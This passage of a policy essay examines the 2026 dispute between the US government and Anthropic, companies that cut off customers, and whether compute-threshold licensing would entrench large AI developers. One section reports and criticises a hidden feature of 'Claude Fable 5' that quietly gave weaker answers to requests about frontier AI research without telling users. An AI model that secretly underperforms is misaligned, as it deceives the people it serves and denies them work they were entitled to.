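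On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products might endanger national security. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs, arguing that Claude was essential to national security.

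Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no defence contractor could do business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military. Formal designations followed in early March under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

The government had a serious argument. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objects to a supplier of critical military technology keeping control over lawful uses of that technology. A commander can't plan around a tool that might refuse an order. The Pentagon also denied wanting the uses Anthropic had forbidden. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, its spokesman said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in weapons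 that operate without human involvement. Nobody disputed that the Pentagon could buy from someone else, and the litigation was about whether it could also punish Anthropic for refusing.

### Two courts, two answers

Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the ban on 26 March while the case continued. Her injunction (Lin, 2026) restored the situation that existed before 27 February but still allowed the Pentagon to change suppliers by lawful means. It didn't affect the designation under the other statute, which only the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. (the D.C. Circuit) could review. On 8 April that court refused to suspend the designation. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in military procurement during a war (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026). According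 to MeriTalk, Anthropic could therefore work for civilian agencies but not for the Pentagon, and contractors could use Claude only outside their Pentagon work.

In her final judgment on 27 August, Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair hearing and misapplied the statute. The government's entire written rationale was a four-page memorandum, completed after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. By then its lawyers had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other AI models, and they relied on a loss of trust in the company.

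Lin thought the government's conduct contradicted its claim to fear sabotage. Hegseth had considered declaring Claude essential days before he declared Anthropic a risk, and his department kept negotiating a contract afterwards. She concluded that officials wanted to make "a public example" of a critic.

A week later, Under Secretary of War Emil Michael said that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", as the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) reported. His statement was accurate about the second designation, which the D.C. Circuit upheld by two votes to one on 25 September.

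| | Defence procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Supply Chain Security Act (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful, 25 September |
| Status in late November | Permanently blocked | In force |

Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* attributes the different results largely to the statutes' wording. The majority held that the Supply Chain Security Act doesn't require a supplier to intend harm. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she read the Act as requiring malicious intent. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer some researchers' questions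 at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms. Lin had found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and that nothing suggested the agency was unhappy with how Anthropic fixed the problem.

The statutes' wording explains only part of the difference, because the two courts also disagreed about motive. Lin concluded that the government was punishing speech, while the D.C. Circuit's majority found no connection with Anthropic's public advocacy and attributed the designation to the company's refusal of a contract term. The majority's reading would also cover almost any company that sells AI to the military. As Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains, it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory update it.

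Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court had announced no decision by late November, so the narrower ban, which covers the use of Claude in Pentagon work, remained in force more than eight months after it began.

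### What the cases prove about capture

If Lin's finding on motive stands, officials punished a critic with a power meant to protect military supply chains, and the Pentagon dispute is a documented case of capture. But two appeal judges considered largely the same facts and saw an ordinary disagreement over contract terms, and the full court may still choose between the two accounts.

The Commerce order is weaker evidence of capture. The government gave a security reason, had at least some evidence for it, and withdrew the order once Anthropic changed its safeguards. But the episode does show that the department could take a product away from users around the world with one private letter that nobody outside Commerce had reviewed.

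Neither action involved chips. Lutnick's letter applied to a model that Anthropic hosted. Even if Anthropic had rented its computing power from ten thousand independent owners, it would have had to obey the letter, and Fable 5 would still have stopped running. Publishing the weights might have kept it running, because users would have had their own copies and the export regulations exempt software that is already widely available.

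Publishing Fable 5's weights to get that protection would have given everyone the hacking abilities that the government said it was worried about. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, and users can remove safeguards from published weights, so publishing Fable 5 would have meant publishing Mythos 5 too. Customers who lost Fable 5 still had other models, including others from Anthropic, so their loss was the difference in quality between Fable 5 and those models for 18 days.

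Published weights would have helped less against the Pentagon, which can forbid its contractors to use any product, even one they run themselves. Publishing the weights would also have made it easier for the military to use Claude without accepting Anthropic's conditions. In this dispute, a company's control over its model restrained the government a little, a possibility that decentralists seldom consider. The restraint was weak because the Pentagon had alternatives. OpenAI reached an agreement with the department within hours of the ban, according to Huamani (2026) of the Associated Press.

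Courts and Congress checked the government, but slowly and incompletely. Lin blocked the broader ban within a month, though her final judgment took six months. The Commerce Department's order ended sooner, but through negotiation with the department, on terms that gave it more influence over future releases. Anthropic could afford two lawsuits at once, and outside parties filed 15 briefs in the Washington case. A small developer with one product might have gone out of business before any court ruled.

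Anthropic doesn't share the decentralists' conclusion. In its statement on the day of the shutdown, it accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It objected to how Commerce had used the power, and later asked for binding rules that apply equally to every frontier developer. The company has its own interests, since a large lab can meet such rules more easily than a small one, and it already restricts what Fable 5's users may do.

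Both cases involve the same company and administration, which were already in open conflict when the June letter arrived. The cases can't show how a different government would treat a different lab, or how often such actions occur. Is-informed letters are private by design. The public learned of this one because a popular product disappeared overnight. If a company complied quietly with a similar letter, its case would not appear in the record.

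## The case record: companies that cut customers off

Companies also refuse customers, and they seldom need a statute to do so because their contracts usually give them the right. The best-documented refusals since 2021 involve cloud companies that stopped providing computing services and AI developers that withheld their models. The customer's next step matters as much as the refusal. However badly a company behaved, it didn't hold a chokepoint if an equivalent supplier was available within days.

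### Refusals by cloud companies

Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump, ran on Amazon's cloud. On 9 January 2021, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon told Parler that it would suspend the account late the next day. Amazon said it had reported 98 posts that encouraged violence and that Parler had no effective way to remove such material. Apple and Google removed Parler's app from their stores in the same few days. Parler sued Amazon, claiming that the contract entitled it to 30 days' notice and that Amazon was helping Twitter get rid of a competitor. A federal judge declined to order Amazon to restore the service and found little evidence of a conspiracy. Parler returned on 15 February with a much smaller host, SkySilk, after five weeks offline.

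Microsoft's dealings with the International Criminal Court (ICC) in 2025 are harder to reconstruct. In February President Trump authorised sanctions against the court, and the US government imposed them on the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had never stopped serving the court itself. Microsoft also said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection, so it is unclear who decided to disconnect him. The court later chose to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package.

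In July 2025 Microsoft cut off email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, days after the European Union sanctioned the refiner. Nayara said it had received no notice, had paid for its licences, and had broken no Indian or American law. It went to the Delhi High Court and moved its email to Rediff, an Indian provider. Microsoft said it was discussing the matter with the EU, and restored the services about a week after cutting them off. A company that does business in many countries has reason to obey the strictest of their laws, so one government's sanctions can affect a customer in another country.

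Microsoft cut off some services to another customer that year, without any government asking it to. In August 2025 the Guardian and its partners reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military surveillance unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Seven weeks later Microsoft disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services because its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. According to the Guardian, the unit had already moved the data and planned to take it to Amazon. Microsoft restrained part of a state with the same contractual power that Amazon had used against Parler, and nobody would have had that power over the unit on a permissionless network.

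### Refusals by model developers

In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies from using its services, wherever they operate, if they are more than 50% owned by firms based in China or other countries it doesn't serve. Chinese firms had been using subsidiaries in Singapore to get around controls on American technology, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*.

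Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) gives two reasons for the restrictions. One is security, since Chinese law can compel companies to help the intelligence services. The other is at least partly commercial, since the companies might use Claude to build their own AI and "compete globally with trusted technology companies". Anthropic announced no transition period or way to appeal. It acted 25 days before the Commerce Department's Affiliates Rule drew almost the same line. The companies it cut off could turn to Chinese models, and RTÉ notes that the absence of American products had encouraged the growth of those models.

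Windsurf, a startup that makes an AI coding tool, had lost most of its direct access to Claude three months earlier. Its chief executive, Varun Mohan, complained of short notice and said Windsurf had wanted to pay for full capacity, according to The American Bazaar. Anthropic's main reason for the cut was commercial. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, pointed to reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf and said "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI" (The Decoder, *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news*, 2025). He also cited a shortage of compute.

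Windsurf could still buy some Claude capacity from other hosts, but not enough. Neowin's *Anthropic cuts off Windsurf's Claude 3.x access* describes how Windsurf withdrew free users' direct access to the affected models and offered Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at a discount. Anthropic had restricted Windsurf, then still an independent company, because of OpenAI's planned takeover. The takeover fell through, another startup bought Windsurf, and direct access to Claude returned in July.

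Cursor, another coding tool, got far more warning. SpaceX, which owns the rival AI developer xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI said it would give Cursor no new models and would stop supplying existing ones after 76 days, the longest notice its contract allowed. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says the company made the decision because it distrusted the new owner. Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms.

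Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". But he also said that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, reported that Cursor also offered Claude and already had its own model, Grok 4.5, built with SpaceX's AI unit. Users could also connect their own OpenAI accounts, but not for autocomplete or background agents, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026).

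Analysts at IDC thought the withdrawal made model access "a competitive instrument" and strengthened OpenAI's own coding tool, Codex (*OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding*, 2026). The withdrawal never took effect. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived, and on 2 December agreed to supply its newest models, with stronger protections on how SpaceX may use their output. OpenAI hasn't explained the change. It may have wanted better terms all along, or it may have decided it needed to keep a popular product's users.

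### Fable 5's hidden limits

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it included a restriction that it meant to hide from users, though it disclosed it in a 319-page safety document called a system card. If a request seemed aimed at developing frontier language models, Fable 5 would still answer, but less well. Customers who know they have been refused can leave, but those who get a worse answer might not know to. Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* quotes the original passage, which gives as examples AI chip design, pretraining pipelines (software for the first and largest stage of training) and "distributed training infrastructure", which a decentralised project needs to build.

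Anthropic could weaken an answer by rewriting the user's request, altering the model's internal activity while it responded, or adding a small set of specially trained parameters. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. These low figures don't rule out a measure aimed only at rivals, which would also affect very little traffic because few organisations build frontier models.

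Researchers objected within hours of the release on 9 June. By the next day Anthropic had apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff", as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) sets out the revised rules, which keep the restriction but end the secrecy. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request now goes to an older model, Opus 4.8, and the user is told. Developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal with a reason, unless they have opted for the older model instead.

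Decentralists saw the episode as support for their cause, and The Defiant devoted a programme to it, *The Fable Backlash*. Will Brown of Prime Intellect, the startup behind INTELLECT-1, said in The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic seemed to be telling the public, "We don't trust anybody else to do AI research." Critics outside that camp included Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, who thought the policy strengthened the suspicion that labs exaggerate safety concerns to justify monopolistic behaviour.

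### Andrew Ng's objection and the replies

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team and now invests in AI startups, argued that Anthropic had used safety to hinder potential competitors. He asked readers to imagine Microsoft forbidding customers to write competing software with its tools, or Google forbidding searches by people building a search engine. He pointed out that Anthropic had also benefited from open research, including his former team's 2017 paper on the architecture of modern language models. He accepted the limits on hacking and biological weapons, but expected the restrictions on AI research and the Commerce order that followed days later to push businesses and governments towards AI that nobody else can switch off.

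One reply is that a company may choose its customers, which American law generally allows, with narrow exceptions, some of which apply to monopolists. Mowshowitz thinks it is legitimate for Anthropic to want to keep others from building frontier models with Fable 5, even if part of the motive is competitive. He objects only to the secrecy. Terms that forbid building competing models are also common in the industry. Ng's comparisons with Microsoft and Google are persuasive largely because those companies dominate their markets, but Anthropic's position is weaker.

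Refusing dangerous users is also part of keeping AI safe, and Amazon gave a similar reason for suspending Parler. Anthropic's system card says that Claude might speed up developers who pose similar risks "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", though it says the severity of the danger is uncertain. But the restriction depends on the subject of the request, not the user's safeguards, so a developer more careful than Anthropic would get the same refusal as a reckless one. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic may use its best model for its own frontier research, which widens its lead. Anthropic planned to let vetted biologists use capabilities that it blocks for everyone else. A similar scheme for AI researchers with good safeguards would fit its stated reason better.

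The last reply is that competition supplies alternatives. In an interview reported by Goldman, Anthropic's head of product management, Dianne Na Penn, said Fable 5 was 10 to 20 points ahead of Opus 4.8 and other frontier models, but she didn't name a test. A researcher who hit the restriction therefore fell back roughly to what everyone had been using the day before the release. By the earlier reasoning about a company's leverage, $V-A$ was small. The secrecy was more serious, because competition protects customers only if they can tell that a product is performing poorly. A researcher who blamed her own code would have had no reason to switch.

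### How soon customers found another supplier

The supplier seems to have made the decision in every case except perhaps that of the ICC prosecutor.

| Refusal | Stated ground | Notice | Appeal | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon: Parler | Safety, under the contract | About a day | Court, unsuccessful | Five weeks |
| Microsoft: ICC prosecutor | US sanctions | Not known | None known | Swiss email by May 2025 |
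| Microsoft: Nayara | EU sanctions | None, according to Nayara | Court petition | Indian email within days |
| Microsoft: Unit 8200 | Contract terms on surveillance | Not known | None known | Reportedly moved the data beforehand |
| Anthropic: Chinese-owned firms | Security and commerce | None announced | None announced | Chinese models already on sale |
| Anthropic: Windsurf | Commerce and scarce compute | Short, according to Windsurf | Direct talks | Partial, at once |
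| OpenAI: Cursor | Distrust of the new owner | 76 days | Negotiation | Other models already in use |
| Anthropic: AI researchers | Safety | In the system card only | Public protest | Older and rival models already available |

Parler came closest to facing a chokepoint, and only because several large companies cut it off at about the same time. The other customers mostly lost convenience or quality, and some lost very little.

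None of the customers in these cases needed thousands of connected chips, and most could move to an ordinary competitor. A developer that lost a 16,000-chip cluster partway through a training run couldn't move the work to a host like SkySilk. So these cases are poor evidence of how much power a cloud company has over someone training a large model.

These cases also don't show that spreading compute over many owners would have helped. It might well have helped Parler, which needed only ordinary servers. But Windsurf and Cursor lacked permission to use a particular model, and independent machines can't run Claude without its weights. An open-weight model could have been a substitute if someone had published one that was good enough.

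### Refusals that leave no public trace

The strongest evidence for the decentralists' argument would be a cloud company refusing compute to an AI developer because of what it was training. There seems to be no public record of such a refusal to a company training a large model. In the nearest example, which is much smaller, Google banned deepfakes in 2022 on Colab, which some hobbyists had been using to train deepfake models. Colab lets people run code on Google's chips, often for free. The export rule of November 2026 may lead to larger refusals, but the government would require them, based on where the customer is headquartered.

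Cloud companies have a strong commercial reason not to refuse AI developers. SpaceX competes with Anthropic, yet Anthropic reportedly pays it $1.25 billion a month to use its data centres (Clubic, *OpenAI fait volte-face*). Few companies would give up that much money to slow a rival. But a customer that large can't easily move to another provider, so SpaceX could do Anthropic considerable harm if it ever decided to give up the money.

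The public record probably misses many refusals. A startup whose application for chips gets no reply may never learn why, and one that depends on its supplier has good reason not to complain. If a customer drops a project because the supplier might object, there is no refusal to report. The public learned of Fable 5's hidden limits because Anthropic published them, which another company might not have done.

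Famous cases also distort the picture in the other direction, because reporters don't cover the millions of customers whom cloud companies serve without incident. A list of refusals therefore can't show how common refusal is. The customers who make the news are also unusually well placed to recover. Nayara could afford to go to court, Cursor belonged to a company that had just paid $60 billion for it, and the researchers who objected to Fable 5 had large audiences. Publicity may have helped bring about the reversals, in which case unknown customers would get fewer of them and spend longer looking for a replacement. Cloud companies and AI developers could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how many accounts they suspend, why, and with how much notice.

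## Economic evidence: whether compute-threshold licensing would entrench the largest developers

No American or European law yet requires a licence to train a model above a compute threshold, so there is no direct evidence of whether such a licence would entrench the largest developers. The evidence has to come from compliance costs, the effects of rules in other industries, and companies' lobbying positions.

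A licensing requirement bars a developer from an activity until an official permits it. A developer that only has to report, test or undergo an audit can go ahead, and is penalised later if it fails to comply. The difference matters most when an official does nothing, because only the developer that needs a licence has to wait before training.

The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed bars large developers from developing or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. This registration requirement is a formality if the state must accept every complete filing, but a licence if an official may refuse one.

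### The licensing dispute of 2023

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate committee that the government might consider "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above a capability threshold (The Washington Times, 2023). He also wanted a new agency that could take licences away. *Certified Safe* (2024) lists other supporters of licensing, including Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley.

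Anderljung and colleagues (2023), some of whom worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, made the fuller case that July in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They noted that aviation, drug manufacturing and banking all require licences, and they distinguished licences to deploy a model from licences to develop one. Deployment licences have more precedents, but they thought these might not be enough for models capable of large-scale harm. They also warned that licensing the systems of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk, and reserved licensing for models that might seriously threaten public safety.

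Jeremy Howard objected the same month in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), arguing that strict licensing and surveillance would probably be ineffective or counterproductive, "concentrating power in unsustainable ways". The investor Marc Andreessen had made a blunter case in June, in *Why AI Will Save the World*, using the economist Bruce Yandle's account of Prohibition, which Baptists supported out of conviction and bootleggers supported because it was good for business. The bootleggers of AI, he argued, were chief executives who would profit from a cartel of government-approved suppliers. That autumn, Andrew Ng said some large companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source software.

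AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* describes the lobbying for licences as a form of regulatory capture. It also considers harms from concentration that are unrelated to price. For example, if every employer screens applicants with the same model, the same person could be turned down by all of them.

Andreessen and Ng argued mainly from companies' motives, which are weak evidence of a rule's effects. A rule can enrich the company that asked for it and still make people safer, and a company can misjudge how a rule will affect it.

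### The thresholds now in law

The laws that followed set thresholds for training compute, which officials can count, instead of the capability threshold that Altman suggested. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk. The three American states with such laws use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the state laws' terms, and the table adds the EU's.

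| Law | Compute line | Revenue line | Duties above the compute line | Further duties above the revenue line | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 10^25 FLOP | None | Notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | None | August 2025 |
| California | 10^26 FLOP | $500 million a year | Publish a transparency report, report incidents within 15 days | Publish and follow a safety framework | January 2026 |
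| New York | 10^26 FLOP | $500 million a year | Publish a transparency report, report incidents within 72 hours | Safety framework, registration every two years | January 2027 |
| Illinois | 10^26 FLOP | $500 million a year | Publish a transparency report, report incidents within 72 hours | Safety framework, yearly registration, yearly independent audit | January 2027, with the framework and audit from 2028 |

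None of these laws requires a licence to train a model. In the American states, a developer above the compute threshold but below the revenue threshold has little to do. Its transparency report must give facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, which a competent company could probably write in a day.

The Illinois text is less clear about two kinds of developer that decentralists care about. It counts the compute of the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, so a startup that adapts a very large open-weight model might have the whole total counted as its own. It also defines a "person" to include any "group of persons acting in concert", which might cover the contributors to a decentralised training run. Such a group could publish a report, but a licensing law would require somebody to apply for the licence and take responsibility for the run,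 and a permissionless network has nobody in that position.

### Federal proposals up to December 2026

Congress hasn't passed a counterpart to the state laws. The leading House bill is the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), every developer above 10^26 FLOP would have to publish transparency reports and disclose incidents. A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years, would also need a safety framework and a yearly audit. A developer with revenue above $5 billion and spending above $10 billion would have to retain a government-licensed verification organisation to continuously assess its safety measures. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, estimates that about five companies would fall in this top tier.

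The bill would license the organisations that check developers, but not the developers themselves. It would let the Commerce Department suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days, and the department would have to justify it if the developer asked for a hearing. Otherwise, a developer could proceed without permission.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may proceed without her Republican co-author. The original version would have stopped states from imposing new duties of the same kind. Since 19 November she has proposed letting stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Democrats won both houses in November but a Republican remains president, and Crowell & Moring's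 *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

The White House has kept to voluntary measures. Its June order on reviewing new models gave the government no authority to block a launch, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains. Companies also signed its September accord voluntarily, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), and an executive order issued the same day imposes no obligations on private parties.

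Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed an actual licensing system. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a framework, not yet a bill, under which every AI company would need a public charter and a new approval every ten years. Congress would decide for companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new authority for the rest. High-risk systems would need federal approval before release. The framework has no compute threshold and doesn't define an AI company, so it could reach far more businesses than any of the laws in the table.

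### The cost of reaching the line

At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes

$$\frac{10^{26}}{4\times10^{14}\times 3600} \approx 69\ \text{million chip-hours},$$

or roughly $140 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. That pays for the final run only. Failed experiments, data and salaries come on top, so anyone who reaches the American line has a good deal more than $140 million to spend. A run at the European line costs about $14 million.

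Most published estimates of compliance costs are for other rules. A 2021 study for the European Commission, led by the research centre CEPS, estimated that a quality management system for high-risk AI uses such as hiring software would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,000 a year to maintain. Frontier safety testing is harder and surely costs more. But even ten times the upper setup estimate would be less than 3% of the cost of a 10^26 run. It would be more than a quarter of the cost of a 10^25 run, so the European threshold of 10^25 is more likely to burden a smaller developer.

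The chief economist of CCIA, a technology trade group, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast points out that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and that the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate covers state AI laws in general and does not measure what an audit would cost a frontier developer.

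The cost of a fixed amount of compute also falls as chips improve. If it halves every two years, a run of 10^26 FLOP will cost

$$140 \times 2^{-t/2}\ \text{million dollars}$$

after $t$ years, which is $35 million after four years and about $4 million after ten. A compliance bill of $1 million would rise from 0.7% of the cost of the run to 3% and then to 23%. A threshold that catches only giants today would therefore catch ordinary companies in the 2030s if nobody changed it.

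The revenue tests exempt most of those companies from the heavier duties. New York's law may protect them further. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the New York law applies only to models with more than $100 million in compute costs, a condition that Latham & Watkins don't list. If Skadden is right, a training run at the compute threshold would fall outside the law once chips rented for less than $1.44 an hour.

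Officials could instead raise the compute threshold. The FRONTIER Act would allow them to do so by rule, while an earlier federal bill, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, left the final decision to Congress. But because better algorithms get more capability out of the same compute, a threshold that rises as chips get cheaper will exempt models more dangerous than those it was meant to catch, while one that stays fixed will cover more and more small developers. A revenue threshold avoids some of this, but it exempts rich laboratories with nothing to sell. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls this the "Ilya loophole" and notes that the FRONTIER Act closes it for the basic duties.

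Penalties can also weigh more heavily on small developers. The FRONTIER Act sets fines of up to $1 million per violation per day for breaching its reporting and audit duties. At that rate, one violation could use up a year's revenue in 50 days for a company earning $50 million. Fines for defying an emergency order could be ten times as high. Europe's maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a small company can be fined a larger share of its turnover than a large one.

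### What happened in other industries

The best-known evidence that regulation favours large companies comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics companies, that more than 27,000 leading websites used. In the week after the law took effect, the websites cut their use of these suppliers by 15% for visitors in the EU. They dropped small suppliers more readily than large ones, the market's relative concentration rose by 17%, and suppliers owned by Google and Facebook gained share. By the end of 2018 the overall change had faded, though it persisted in advertising, which regulators had scrutinised most.

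*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. It attributes the exit of about a third of the available apps to the GDPR, and finds that the entry of new apps fell by half in the quarters after the law took effect. The law reached nearly the whole European market at once, so its effect is hard to separate from other changes in the store at the time.

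Neither result carries over directly to a compute threshold. The GDPR applies to a two-person app company as well as to Google, but a two-person company will not train a 10^26 FLOP model. The app study is therefore a better guide to the effects of a threshold that is too low than to the effects of today's laws.

The websites' behaviour may apply better to AI. They seem to have dropped small suppliers partly because large ones looked safer under a new law. A bank choosing an AI model might likewise prefer a laboratory that has passed an independent audit, even if the law exempts smaller competitors. The exemption would save a small developer the cost of an audit, but its customers would not have the reassurance that an audit provides.

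American banking is a closer comparison for licensing itself, and it is also Jayapal's model. The number of new banks fell from roughly 100 a year before the financial crisis to about one a year afterwards, and many people blamed tighter regulation. In *Where Are All the New Banks?*, Adams and Gramlich modelled banks' decisions to enter the market using data from 1976 to 2013. They concluded that at least 75% of the fall would have happened without any change in the rules, because low interest rates and a weak economy had made banking less profitable. So a collapse in entry after a rule tightens may have little to do with the rule. But regulation could still explain up to a quarter of the fall, which is a large effect, and existing banks needed no new permission to stay in business.

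Regulation can also help newcomers. In 2016 Britain's financial regulator opened a "sandbox", in which selected young companies could test products on real customers under supervision. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) found that companies raised 15% more capital after entering than companies that had not entered, and that their chance of raising any capital rose by half. The paper suggests that the scheme reduced investors' uncertainty about the companies and about how the regulator would treat them. The regulator chose the participants, so some of the difference could be because it picked better companies.

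An AI licensing body could run something similar, and a credible safety assessment might well help an unknown laboratory find investors. But the British companies needed modest sums, and 15% more funding would enable very few startups to afford a $140 million training run.

China has come closest to licensing AI in practice, since its internet regulator vets chatbots before companies offer them to the public. About 300 generative AI services had completed the process by the end of 2024, which suggests that prior approval doesn't always limit the market to a handful of suppliers. However, the process covers public release, not training, and it is unclear from the count how many of the companies trained their own models.

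### Who lobbied for which rules

The large laboratories have not consistently pushed for licensing and safety rules, as would be expected if those rules mainly served them. In 2022 OpenAI urged European officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk in themselves, according to documents that *Time* published in June 2023. In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety plans and audits for models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and $100 million to train. Although the bill was much milder than the licence Altman had suggested a year earlier, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did Ng and Andreessen's investment firm. Anthropic asked for amendments and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The governor vetoed it.

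The laboratories have been more supportive of the lighter laws that followed. Da Costa's *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois* reports that Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025, and that OpenAI backed the Illinois bill in 2026 while industry trade groups opposed it. Both companies already published much of what these laws require. Latham & Watkins expects that developers that comply with the California and New York laws won't need to spend significantly more to comply with the Illinois law until its audits begin in 2028.

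In November 2026 Anthropic circulated a draft federal AI bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises the framework behind it, which would cover only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. Exempting smaller developers is evidence against the idea that Anthropic wants to burden them. The draft does serve Anthropic in other ways. It would override some state laws, and it would let only the Commerce Department block a model, and only with a federal judge's approval. In June the department took Fable 5 off the market with a letter, which it couldn't have done under the draft.

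Much of the opposition has come from people whom a cartel of laboratories would not threaten. CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it. In Utah, a bill with the same 10^26 and $500 million thresholds died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Four months after helping to defeat that transparency bill, the federal government used export law to stop a model outright.

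On this record, the companies seem to welcome rules close to their existing practice and resist rules that would constrain them. They don't seem to have campaigned consistently for licences. This is some evidence against Andreessen's account of the laboratories' motives, though a company might support a mild law because it expects a harsher one otherwise.

### Exemptions and discretion

Supporters of compute thresholds can answer the charge of entrenchment by arguing that a high threshold doesn't affect small firms. At present costs, this is right. Universities, hobbyists and nearly all startups will never spend $140 million on one training run, so a licence required only above that level can't stop them from doing anything they could otherwise do.

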